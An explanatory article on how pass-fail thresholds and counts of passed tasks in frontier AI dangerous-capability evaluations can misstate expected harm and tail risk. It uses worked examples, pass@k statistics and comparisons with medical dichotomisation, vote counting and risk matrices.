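# How pass-fail thresholds in AI capability evaluations can misstate overall risk

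## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and where does pass or fail come in?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could help cause severe harm, such as building a working cyberattack or planning a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests around each major release, often with help from outside evaluators and government institutes. They publish many of the results in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model. The companies have tied their safeguards to these results, so when a company concludes that a model has reached a certain level of ability, it restricts who may use the model and for what, guards the model's files more closely, or delays the release.

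Most of these tests produce a number, typically the share of attempts that succeeded. Before the company decides on safeguards, that number usually becomes a yes or no, and the company may then count the yeses (for example, three evaluations passed out of four). This count is easy to read, but it is much less clear whether it fairly summarizes risk, since both the chance of a disaster and its size are matters of degree.

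### From a feared harm to a score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, they take some action, such as withholding the model. Proxy tasks are necessary because nobody can let a model attack a real hospital to find out whether it would succeed.

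Developers commonly choose the tasks by looking for a bottleneck, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A bottleneck is a skill or piece of knowledge that most would-be attackers lack. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, the evaluators test whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Developers can use fewer resources by comparing the new model with an older one they have already judged safe. They can also simulate a long stretch of the threat with human volunteers, some with the model and some without, though this takes more resources.

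Suppose a developer fears that criminals with little technical skill will use its model to break into hospital networks. Security experts advise that such criminals tend to get stuck turning a description of a software flaw into a working attack, so the developer builds a task to test that step. It sets up a mail server with a known flaw in a sealed test network, gives the model a description of the flaw and some standard tools, and hides a string on the server that only a successful intruder could read. The model makes 20 attempts, called runs. It retrieves the string in nine of them. In six, it gains partial control of the server's memory but runs out of time before it can execute a command. In the other five, it makes no progress.

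### Three places where a graded result turns binary

The developer has to decide how to score the six near misses. If it marks each run as a success or failure, the near misses count the same as the five runs that made no progress, and the success rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If it gives half credit for partial control, the score is 60%. Both methods are defensible, because partial control is useless to a gang that cannot finish the job but may be very useful to one that can.

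Some capability tests give credit for partial progress, while others score each task as all or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds. On the ExploitBench benchmark, a grader checks for 16 separate achievements on the way to a full exploit and gives partial credit. On ExploitGym, the model earns nothing for a challenge unless it executes code on the target through the intended flaw. A virology test also uses all-or-nothing scoring. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

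The developer then compares the success rate with a pass mark. If the mark is 50%, the model fails the mail-server task, just as it would have with a success rate of 2%.

The source of the threshold varies. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative thresholds", and for several biology tests it uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For newer tests of biological design, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting a threshold for these tests "is difficult". The Frontier Model Forum also counts setting thresholds among the most challenging parts of the work. It points out that setting a threshold at expert level means assuming that risk becomes unacceptable only once the model, or a novice using it, gets close to an expert's performance.

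Finally, the developer combines the pass-fail results from its tasks. Suppose the mail-server task is one of four, the model passes two and fails two, and the developer's rule is that three passes call for stronger safeguards. The developer then releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. If one more of the 20 mail-server runs had succeeded, the task would have reached 50%, the model would have passed three tasks, and the developer would have strengthened the safeguards. Twenty runs are too few to show which side of 50% the model's underlying success rate is on, since nine successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

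Companies seldom follow a rule as mechanical as this one. In biology, OpenAI reports that three of four evaluations exceeded their indicative thresholds, and it decided to treat the model as highly capable as a precaution. But it also draws on red-teaming (attempts by experts to misuse the model), outside testing and laboratory studies with people, and it says further studies of that kind could change the conclusion. For cybersecurity, it gives no count. It weighed benchmark results together with supervised laboratory exercises in which its own experts had the model work on a real browser and operating system.

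### The levels that the verdicts feed

The evaluation's final result is a capability level, meaning a level of ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The definitions are in prose and do not translate readily into a success rate. One way for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, but "many" does not give a number to use as a pass mark.

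Google has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. Evaluators also check for "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches a Critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the risk from a model that has reached none of the Critical or Tracked levels as acceptable, whether the model is far below the lowest level or just short of it.

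GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic formerly linked capability levels to sets of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, such as automating AI research and giving people with basic technical training significant help with chemical or biological weapons. But it now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic had already met this difficulty in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than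 we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

The decision can also have more than two outcomes. In August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. This was a coarse statement of probability, but OpenAI acted on it by tightening its security controls and pausing internal work with the model that did not meet the tighter controls. The firm verdict came about three weeks later.

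### Success in the test, capability, uplift and harm

The 45% result on the mail-server task describes 20 runs in a sealed network, but the developer wants to know about the risk to hospitals. A couple of other quantities lie between the two, and people discussing evaluation results often switch from one to the next without making the change clear.

Capability is what a model can do when someone draws out its full ability, with good tools, good instructions and enough time. A model's test results can fall well short of its capability. In an older example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw in a benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024),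 in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound. OpenAI also describes its results as a lower bound.

Refusals also lower the score, because a model trained to decline dangerous questions will decline some that it could have answered. To correct for this, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model, leaves refused questions out of the calculation.

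A test score can also overstate a model's capability. On one ExploitBench task, Astra received a description of a particular flaw and failed to exploit it, but broke in by recalling a different, already published flaw in the same software. OpenAI cites this as a reason to think that exposure to old vulnerabilities during training may have inflated the model's results. The break-in is therefore weak evidence that Astra could exploit software whose flaws have not been published.

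Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what other tools allow. If 25% of novices manage the mail-server attack with a search engine and 30% manage it with a search engine and the model, the uplift is five percentage points, regardless of how the model scores by itself. Measuring uplift takes human participants and a comparison group, so it is slow and expensive. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% had succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about 34% with the model.) In the other, 153 participants did the physical work in a laboratory, and AI had no significant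 effect on whether they completed the several stages. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026, and the absence of a significant effect does not show that the effect was zero. Even so, the two results are a reason not to treat success on paper as success in the laboratory.

Actual harm also depends on factors outside the model. The gang has to exist and want to attack hospitals, the hospitals must not have repaired the flaw, and the intrusion has to go unnoticed. For a pathogen, an attacker also needs materials and equipment, which no model supplies. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on who uses it. CSIS pictures each actor as already partway up a ladder. An expert group with its own laboratory may need only the last rung, while a novice with the same model remains far from the top.

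The companies define their levels towards the far end of this chain and test at the near end. Google defines its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI defines High in biology as meaningful assistance to novices, then tests mainly whether the model can answer troubleshooting questions. OpenAI connects the two with an openly stated hypothesis that laboratory know-how is one of the main bottlenecks. Such a hypothesis matters more when the model fails the test. If the skill is necessary, a model that lacks it cannot supply the whole attack. But if the same harm can be reached another way, as Barnett and Thiergart stress, a failed proxy task offers little reassurance.

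### What a verdict keeps and what it drops

A modal summary gives only the most likely outcome and leaves out how likely it is. For example, a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of rain gives a modal summary by saying only that it will be dry.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harmful event's probability times its severity. Suppose a model adds a 10% chance a year of an attack that costs $10 million and a 1% chance a year of one that costs $1 billion. The expected annual harm is $1 million plus $10 million, so most of it comes from the less likely attack. Tail risk is the chance of outcomes that are unlikely but far worse than the typical one, which here is the 1% chance of losing $1 billion. A model that caused $11 million of petty fraud every year would have the same expected harm without that tail risk.

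If the pass mark is a 50% success rate, the verdict on a task gives the more likely outcome of a single run. A model that succeeds 45% of the time is more likely to fail than succeed on its next run, so "fail" is correct in that sense. (At exactly 50%, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the developer needs a convention for which verdict to give.) But a reader who sees only the verdict doesn't learn the 45% success rate, and can't calculate expected harm without it.

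With other pass marks, the verdict does not always match the most likely outcome. If the mark is 80%, a model that completes a task in 70% of runs fails it, even though any one run is more likely to succeed than not. OpenAI's mark on the virology test is 31%, so a model that scored 40% would pass while getting most questions wrong. That verdict shows only whether the model scored above or below an expert's score. Similar information is still lost, however, because success rates of 5% and 79% both count as fails under the 80% mark.

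An overall score on a test with many questions loses some information even before a pass mark is applied. A score of 40% could come from a model that always answers the same 40% of the questions correctly and never the rest, or from one that has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. An attacker who can try again and can recognize a correct answer would much prefer the second model.

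## How can a count of passes hide expected harm and tail risk?

A reader who learns that a model passed three evaluations out of four usually wants to know how much harm the model could do. The count answers a different question, and the gap is easiest to see in a formula. Take a suite, meaning a set of tasks that a developer reports together for one kind of risk. For task i, let Nᵢ be the number of attempts a year that people would make, with the model's help, at the harmful act the task stands for. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and hᵢ the average harm when it does. With n tasks in the suite,

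expected harm = N₁p₁h₁ + N₂p₂h₂ + … + Nₙpₙhₙ

The verdict count is just the number of tasks whose pᵢ reaches the pass mark.

Suppose gangs would make 20 attempts a year on hospital mail servers, and each successful intrusion would cost $2 million. With a 45% success rate, the expected harm is 20 × 0.45 × $2 million, or $18 million a year. With a 2% success rate, it is $0.8 million. Both rates fall below a 50% mark, so the count is the same. (The success rate from the sealed test network is only a stand-in for pᵢ.)

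The count therefore records only whether the success rate on each task was above or below the mark. It ignores how far the rate was from the mark, how many people would attempt the task, and how much harm a success would do. The total also doesn't show which tasks the model passed, so three passes on minor tasks look the same as three passes on the most harmful ones.

### Three worked examples

In the first two examples, every task has a severity of 1 and the model attempts each task once per round, so expected harm equals the expected number of successes.

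Model A succeeds 40% of the time on each of ten tasks. Model B succeeds 60% of the time on three of them and 1% of the time on the other seven. If the pass threshold is 50%, A passes none and B passes three, so B looks more dangerous. But in one attempt at each task, A averages 10 × 0.4 = 4 successes, while B averages 3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.01 = 1.87. If the tasks are independent, A's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, and B's is 1 − 0.4³ × 0.99⁷, or 94%. The gap is much larger for four or more successes, where A has a 62% chance and B has less than a 2% chance.

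Moving the mark to 40% would fix the comparison between A and B, because A would pass all ten tasks and B would still pass three. But it would misrank other pairs, such as a model that scores 35% on all ten tasks and one that scores 45% on three and zero on the rest.

B is still the more dangerous model, in expected harm, if the three tasks it is good at are more than about 4.6 times as severe as the other seven. The count would then rank the two models correctly, but only by luck, since it doesn't depend on severity.

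The second example follows one model as it improves. Its success rate on each of the ten tasks rises from 5% to 45%. Expected successes increase ninefold, from 0.5 to 4.5, but every verdict is still "fail", so the count of passes stays at zero. The next version reaches 55% on every task. Expected successes rise by only 22%, to 5.5, but the count jumps from zero to ten.

In the third example, the tasks differ in severity. The model succeeds 90% of the time on each of nine tasks of severity 1, and 5% of the time on one task of severity 1,000. It passes nine of the ten tasks, which is not reassuring, but the count draws attention to the wrong ones. The nine passed tasks contribute 9 × 0.9 × 1 = 8.1 to expected harm, while the failed task contributes 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, or 86% of the 58.1 total.

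This matters when the developer chooses what to fix. If it blocked the nine passed tasks completely, the count would fall from nine to zero, but 86% of the expected harm would remain. Cutting the success rate on the severe task from 5% to 1% instead would leave the count at nine but reduce expected harm by more than two thirds, to 18.1.

Unequal exposure has the same effect as unequal severity because Nᵢ and hᵢ enter the formula in the same way. On average, 1,000 people attempting a task with a 5% success rate succeed 50 times, while ten people attempting a task with a 90% success rate succeed nine times.

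### The chance of a very bad outcome

Expected harm is an average, so it reveals little about the worst cases. A common measure of these is the exceedance probability, the chance that total harm goes above a stated level. A hospital may be able to absorb losses of 5 but be ruined by losses of 50, so the person running it would want to know the chance of each.

Two suites can have the same number of passes and the same expected harm but different tail risk. Model A's suite has ten tasks of severity 1, each of which the model completes 40% of the time. Suppose we replace one of them with a task of severity 100 that the model completes 0.4% of the time. The old task and the new one each contribute 0.4 to expected harm, so expected harm is 4 in both suites, and the model passes no tasks in either. Assuming the tasks are independent, the exceedance probabilities are as follows:

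| Total harm above | Ten tasks of severity 1 | Nine of severity 1, one of severity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |

The first suite is worse at low levels of harm, but its total harm cannot exceed 10. The second has about a 1 in 250 chance of reaching 100 or more. Whether the second suite is worse overall depends on how much the reader minds extreme losses, and a count of passes cannot inform that choice. Reporting the success rates might not help much either, because 20 runs at a true rate of 0.4% would usually show no successes.

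If the tasks tended to succeed or fail together, these percentages would change but the expected harm would not. Each severity figure hᵢ is also an average, so it can hide tail risk. A successful attack that always causes a harm of 1 has the same average severity as one that causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and no harm otherwise, but only the second can produce a disaster.

### Splitting a measurement into two groups

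Medical statisticians have studied in detail how much information is lost when a single cutoff replaces a measurement. Clinical researchers often turn a measurement such as age or blood pressure into "high" and "low" before they relate it to patients' outcomes. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) reports that if the measurement follows a bell curve and the researcher splits it at the median, the analysis is about 65% as efficient as one that keeps the original numbers, which is like throwing away a third of the patients. For an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones, the efficiency falls to 48%.

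They then reanalysed a trial of the drug azathioprine in 207 patients with a chronic liver disease. A statistical model that kept age and bilirubin (a blood marker of liver function) as continuous numbers explained about 61% of the variation in survival. The same kind of model explained about 47% when both measurements were split at the median. The split also changed the estimate of the drug's effect, because the treated patients happened to have slightly different bilirubin levels from the others and the analysis had to correct for that. With bilirubin split into two groups, the drug appeared to lower the death rate by 24%, which could easily have been due to chance. With bilirubin kept continuous, the estimate was 39%, which was unlikely to be due to chance. Royston and colleagues call this trial a rather extreme example because the treatment groups were unusually unbalanced.

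The 65% figure doesn't apply to capability evaluations. It describes how precisely a researcher can estimate a relationship across many patients after a split at the median. A developer has only a handful of tasks and takes its pass mark from expert scores or expert judgment. The amount of information lost therefore depends on where the success rates lie, and can range from negligible to nearly total, as in the second example above.

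They also observe that people just either side of a cutoff look very different although they are nearly alike, and that people within a group look alike although their risks may vary widely. In much the same way, a 50% threshold separates models at 49% and 51% but groups together models at 5% and 45%.

Doctors need categories because they have to decide whether to treat a patient. Royston and colleagues therefore recommend combining the continuous measurements into a single risk score first, and dividing patients into groups only at the end. A developer that counts passes does the reverse, converting each task's result to a pass or fail before adding up the results. Suppose the developer had instead added up each model's expected successes and set a threshold of 3 on the total. Model A, with 4, would have been above the threshold, and Model B, with 1.87, would have been below it. The decision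 would still have been a yes or no, but it would have reflected the expected harm.

A milder remedy is to use more than two groups. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, note that with four or five groups the loss of information can be quite small. Five equal bands of 20 percentage points would have shown the rise from 5% to 45% in the second example as a move from the lowest band to the middle one. They would be much less useful for rare, severe harms. Success rates of 0.1% and 10% would both fall in the lowest band, even though on a task of severity 1,000 they mean expected harms of 1 and 100. Bands that each cover a tenfold range would be better for such tasks.

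The practice persists in medicine despite this criticism. The review *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* found that 67 of 118 studies had put at least one continuous measurement into categories. The most common choice was two groups, and 56 of the 67 studies gave no reason. Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, attribute the habit to simplicity, ignorance of its drawbacks and the alternatives, and a wish to make the tools easier to adopt. The last reason also matters for AI evaluators, because some readers of a system card will not work through ten success rates.

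### Counting votes across studies

Scientists have also added up verdicts in research synthesis, which combines many studies of the same question. In the simplest method, called vote counting, a reviewer sorts the studies into those with a statistically significant effect in favour, those with a significant effect against, and those with no significant effect, then takes the largest group as the answer. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin examined the method in 1980, and Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, sums up their finding as "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions".

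Suppose a treatment works, but each study is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting the effect. A reviewer who requires a majority of studies to be significant will reach the right conclusion about 17% of the time with ten studies. With 100 studies, the figure falls below 2%, because the share of significant studies gets closer to 40% as studies are added. The extra studies contain more than enough information to establish the effect, but the reviewer discards most of it by counting each result only as significant or not.

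The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide for reviews of medical trials, now calls vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable" (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*). McKenzie and Brennan point out that the method's statistical power tends to zero as studies accumulate, except where the studies are large and the effects at least moderate. They also warn that reviewers often count votes without noticing, by writing phrases such as "3 of 10 studies showed improvement". OpenAI's statement that three of four biology evaluations exceeded their thresholds has the same form, though OpenAI combined it with other evidence.

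The comparison with capability evaluations has a limit. Medical studies in a review all estimate roughly the same effect, so an insignificant result often means only that the study was too small. The tasks in a suite usually test different skills, and a model that fails one may truly lack that skill. More runs would then make the verdict more accurate. If Model A has a true success rate of 40% on a task, it has about a 24% chance of passing at the 50% mark in 20 runs, and well under 1% in 200 runs. The count would more accurately measure how many of A's success rates exceed 50%, but that number would still be a poor guide to A's expected harm.

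The argument against vote counting applies fully to uplift trials, which tend to be small because they are expensive. If three trials each measured a moderate increase that was not statistically significant, "none of three trials showed uplift" would be a poor summary, and pooling the three estimates might show a clear effect.

McKenzie and Brennan accept one kind of vote counting. If studies report only whether the effect was positive or negative, a reviewer may count the results in each direction, as long as the reviewer ignores statistical significance and presents the count alongside any available estimates of effect size. Such a count can show whether there is any effect, but not how large it is. An evaluator could similarly count the tasks that a model solved at least once, as evidence of which abilities it has at all.

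A more detailed example, from genetics, sets several middling results against one extreme result. *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis* (Song and Tseng, 2014) compares invented genes across five studies. Each study gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the gene had no effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence. Gene A has a p-value of 0.1 in all five studies. Gene B has an extremely small p-value in one study and 0.9 in the other four. A reviewer who counts results below the usual cutoff of 0.05 would find none for gene A and one for gene B.

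Established methods for combining the five p-values give different answers. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all the studies, finds both genes significant. Using only the smallest p-value detects only B, and using only the largest detects only A. Song and Tseng conclude that the choice of method depends on whether the researcher is looking for an effect in at least one study, in most, or in all. Their numbers can't be applied to success rates, because p-values measure evidence and success rates measure performance. But an evaluator has to make the same choice, because some harms need only one success and others need many. An evaluator who just counts passes makes that choice without considering it.

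### Putting frequency and severity on a grid

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a table with categories of frequency along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such a table can give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks. A typical matrix may also correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

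*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. The first spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but a one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds), more than five times as much as the second.

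*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) gives a geometric reason. If risk is probability times severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. The borders of the matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across any border it meets. Close to that border, some hazards on the "low" side carry more risk than some on the "high" side. Cox used this to prove that no red cell can share an edge with a green cell if every red hazard is to carry more risk than every green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours.

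A pass mark is a horizontal border of this kind, and the only two categories touch along its whole length. Suppose the pass mark is 50%, and a model completes one task 51% of the time, with a severity of 5, and another 49% of the time, with a severity of 6. The model passes the first and fails the second, but the second has the higher expected harm per attempt, at 2.94 compared with 2.55.

Reversals come from comparing or adding up tasks of different severity. They can't happen on a single task, because its severity is fixed and a higher success rate never gets a worse verdict. The count is also cruder than the matrices Cox criticised, which have an axis for severity. Developers do consider severity when they define capability levels and decide which harms to test for.

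Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is rated medium, and its risk (severity times frequency) is 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Along this line, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so a manager who followed the ratings would get every such comparison wrong.

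Capability tests probably show the same negative relationship between severity and success. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing that orders tests by severity. They note that evaluators and safety researchers expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve. If so, a test suite will tend to contain many passes on milder tasks and low, failing success rates on the most severe ones, as in the third example.

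Bova and colleagues use the most severe level at which a model has passed a test, rather than the number of passes, as a lower bound on how dangerous it is. This keeps minor passes from adding up to a large number, but the result still depends on what counts as passing. In the third example, a pass mark of 50% would put the model at severity 1. If a single success in 20 runs were enough, the model would have a 64% chance of reaching severity 1,000. Bova and colleagues also leave harm out of their model, so the highest level passed does not give an expected harm.

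Despite the theorem, it is unclear how often reversals happen in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the idea on Canadian data for 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition that worried Cox. Even so, the infections that the matrix rated medium had higher calculated risks than those it rated low. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, got a medium rating, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 got a low one.

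They concluded that the problem was real but limited in scope, and that people should keep using matrices, with care. This is only weak reassurance, because their real data contained no high-risk hazards. Even those data showed the loss of detail, since the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk.

A failed task with a 5% success rate carries more expected harm than a passed task with a 90% success rate if it is more than 18 times as severe, assuming equal numbers of attempts. A severity gap that large may be unusual within a suite of similar software exploits, but it is easy to imagine between petty fraud and an attack on a power grid.

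Vatanpour and colleagues also quote an international risk assessment standard under which users cannot add up risk matrix ratings, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A rule that requires stronger safeguards for three passes out of four relies on such an equivalence.

### When a count is good enough, and when it overstates risk

Under some conditions the count tracks expected harm closely. If every task has the same severity and the same number of attempts, expected harm is proportional to the sum of the success rates. That sum is close to the count when every rate is near 0 or 1. Suppose a model completes seven tasks at least 98% of the time and three tasks at most 2% of the time. The count is 7 and the sum of the rates is between 6.86 and 7.06, so publishing a more elaborate figure would add little.

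A count of zero passes needs caution because it can hide large differences in expected harm. Ten tasks with a 2% success rate and ten with a 0.02% success rate both give a count of zero, but other things equal, the expected harm is a hundred times larger in the first case. If there are millions of attempts, or the harm is catastrophic, that difference may matter more than any pass on other tasks.

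When severities differ between tasks, the count can also safely rank two models if the new one does at least as well as the old one on every task, with the same exposure and severities. The new model's count and expected harm must then both be at least as high as the old one's. The count may fail to register an improvement, as in the second example, but it can't put the two models in the wrong order. That can happen only when each model is better at something, as Models A and B are. Successive versions from one developer may often do at least as well as their predecessors on every task, but this pattern is probably less common between models from different developers.

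The count overstates risk when the model only just passes. A model that succeeds 51% of the time on each of ten tasks gets a count of ten, the same as a model that succeeds 100% of the time, but its expected harm is about half as large. A lower pass mark makes the overstatement worse. With a 31% mark, a model at 35% on each task would pass all ten but succeed on only 3.5 per round on average.

Small samples can also inflate the count. If the pass mark is 50% and each task is run 20 times, a model with a true success rate of 40% on every task would pass two or three tasks out of ten by luck. When tests differ greatly in size, counting them equally can give weaker evidence more weight than stronger evidence. *Why vote-counting is bad* contrasts a couple of very small studies that found large effects with one much more serious follow-up study. Counting votes in such a case can suggest an effect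 that probably isn't there.

Several passes may also reflect a single skill. If a developer tests the same kind of exploit with ten slightly different tasks, readers could mistake ten passes for ten separate dangers when there may be only one. Even ten separate abilities may not lead to any harm if the model can't do another step that an attack requires.

Finally, a count of passes doesn't measure uplift. If qᵢ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with other tools, and the number of attempts stays the same, the model adds Nᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)hᵢ to expected harm through task i. Suppose the model raises novices' success rate from 58% with a search engine to 60% on one task, and from 5% to 45% on another. The first task counts as a pass and the second as a fail, even though the model adds 2 percentage points on the first and 40 on the second.

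## How do repeated attempts and wide use change the result?

The formula for expected harm multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts, which gives an average. But many attackers need only one success and can keep trying until they get it. A model with a low success rate on a single run may therefore be almost certain to succeed at least once over many attempts.

### One success, or success every time

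Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. It fails on all of n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 5%, 20 runs give a 64% chance of at least one success. At 2%, 35 runs give roughly an even chance and 100 runs give 87%.

Evaluators call the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds pass@k. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, p. As k grows, pass@k rises, while the chance that all k runs succeed, pᵏ, falls. The model that broke into the mail server in 45% of runs has a pass@5 of 95%, but only about a 2% chance of succeeding in all five runs. With a pass mark of 50%, it fails on pass@1, passes on pass@5, and fails if all five runs must succeed.

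The right statistic depends on who is using the model and for what. A gang that needs only one way into a hospital's network cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Success on every run matters to a hospital that wants an AI agent to process every prescription correctly, and to a company whose model has to refuse a dangerous request each time a user rephrases it.

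An evaluator can estimate pass@k from a larger set of runs by calculating how often k runs picked at random from the set would include at least one success. With 9 successes in 20 runs, 11 runs failed. The chance that two randomly chosen runs both failed is (11 × 10) / (20 × 19), or 29%, so the estimate of pass@2 is 71%. With 20 runs, this method works only up to k = 20. To estimate pass@100 from them, the evaluator has to assume that a formula holds beyond the data.

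### The same average can hide very different tasks

The formula applies to a single task. It can give a badly wrong answer when applied to a suite's average success rate, because the average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose a model averages 5% across 20 tasks. If its rate is 5% on every task, it would solve about 13 of them at least once in 20 runs at each. If it always succeeds on one task and never on the other 19, it would solve only that one, whether it had 20 runs at each task or 20,000.

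Real suites usually fall in between. If half the tasks have a 10% success rate and the other half have a 0% rate, 20 runs at each task would solve about 44% of all the tasks. For any average success rate, pass@k is highest when every task has the same rate, so putting a suite's average into the formula gives an upper limit on its pass@k.

The results on SRE-Bench show how large the gap can be. This benchmark has 262 challenges in which the model must work out what a program does without its source code. A challenge counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. OpenAI reports the results for four runs, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model's launch, also lists the results for one run. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The middle column shows the formula's prediction if every challenge were equally hard.

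| Model | One run | Four runs, if all challenges were equally hard | Four runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |

With three more runs, Astra's share of unsolved challenges fell from 12% to less than 1%, or about two of 262. Sol's share fell only from 44% to 31%, because it repeatedly failed most of the challenges it had missed. Most of Astra's failures were closer to bad luck. One-run scores alone don't show this difference, which matters to an attacker deciding whether to try again.

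### When retrying helps an attacker

Retrying is useful only if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone who receives 20 different answers, only one of them right, and cannot check them has a 5% chance of choosing correctly. Software exploits are often easy to check, because the attacker can run each one against a private copy of the target. Laboratory protocols are much harder to check, because each test may take weeks and use up scarce materials.

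Failure also has to be cheap. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one success. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 34%

however long the attacker is willing to continue. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign, the figure drops to under 10%. An attacker who can rehearse offline avoids much of this risk, at least until the real attack.

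The cost of each success also matters. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each successful solution with Astra cost about a third as much in computing fees as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about three times as many successes. A verdict based on the success rate per run would not change if runs became cheaper.

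It's also unclear what should count as one attempt. In one of OpenAI's supervised exercises, Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem), and it took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit. A run like this can include many failed ideas. If an evaluator stopped it after an hour and started again, the same model would get a lower pass@1. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with a time or token limit, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym results, which show how success changes with the number of tokens the model produces.

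### The choice of statistic in the Astra results

Irregular tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios in which the model has to plan, carry out several stages and recover from mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate was 59%, but that it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Sol averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI's system card, solved six.

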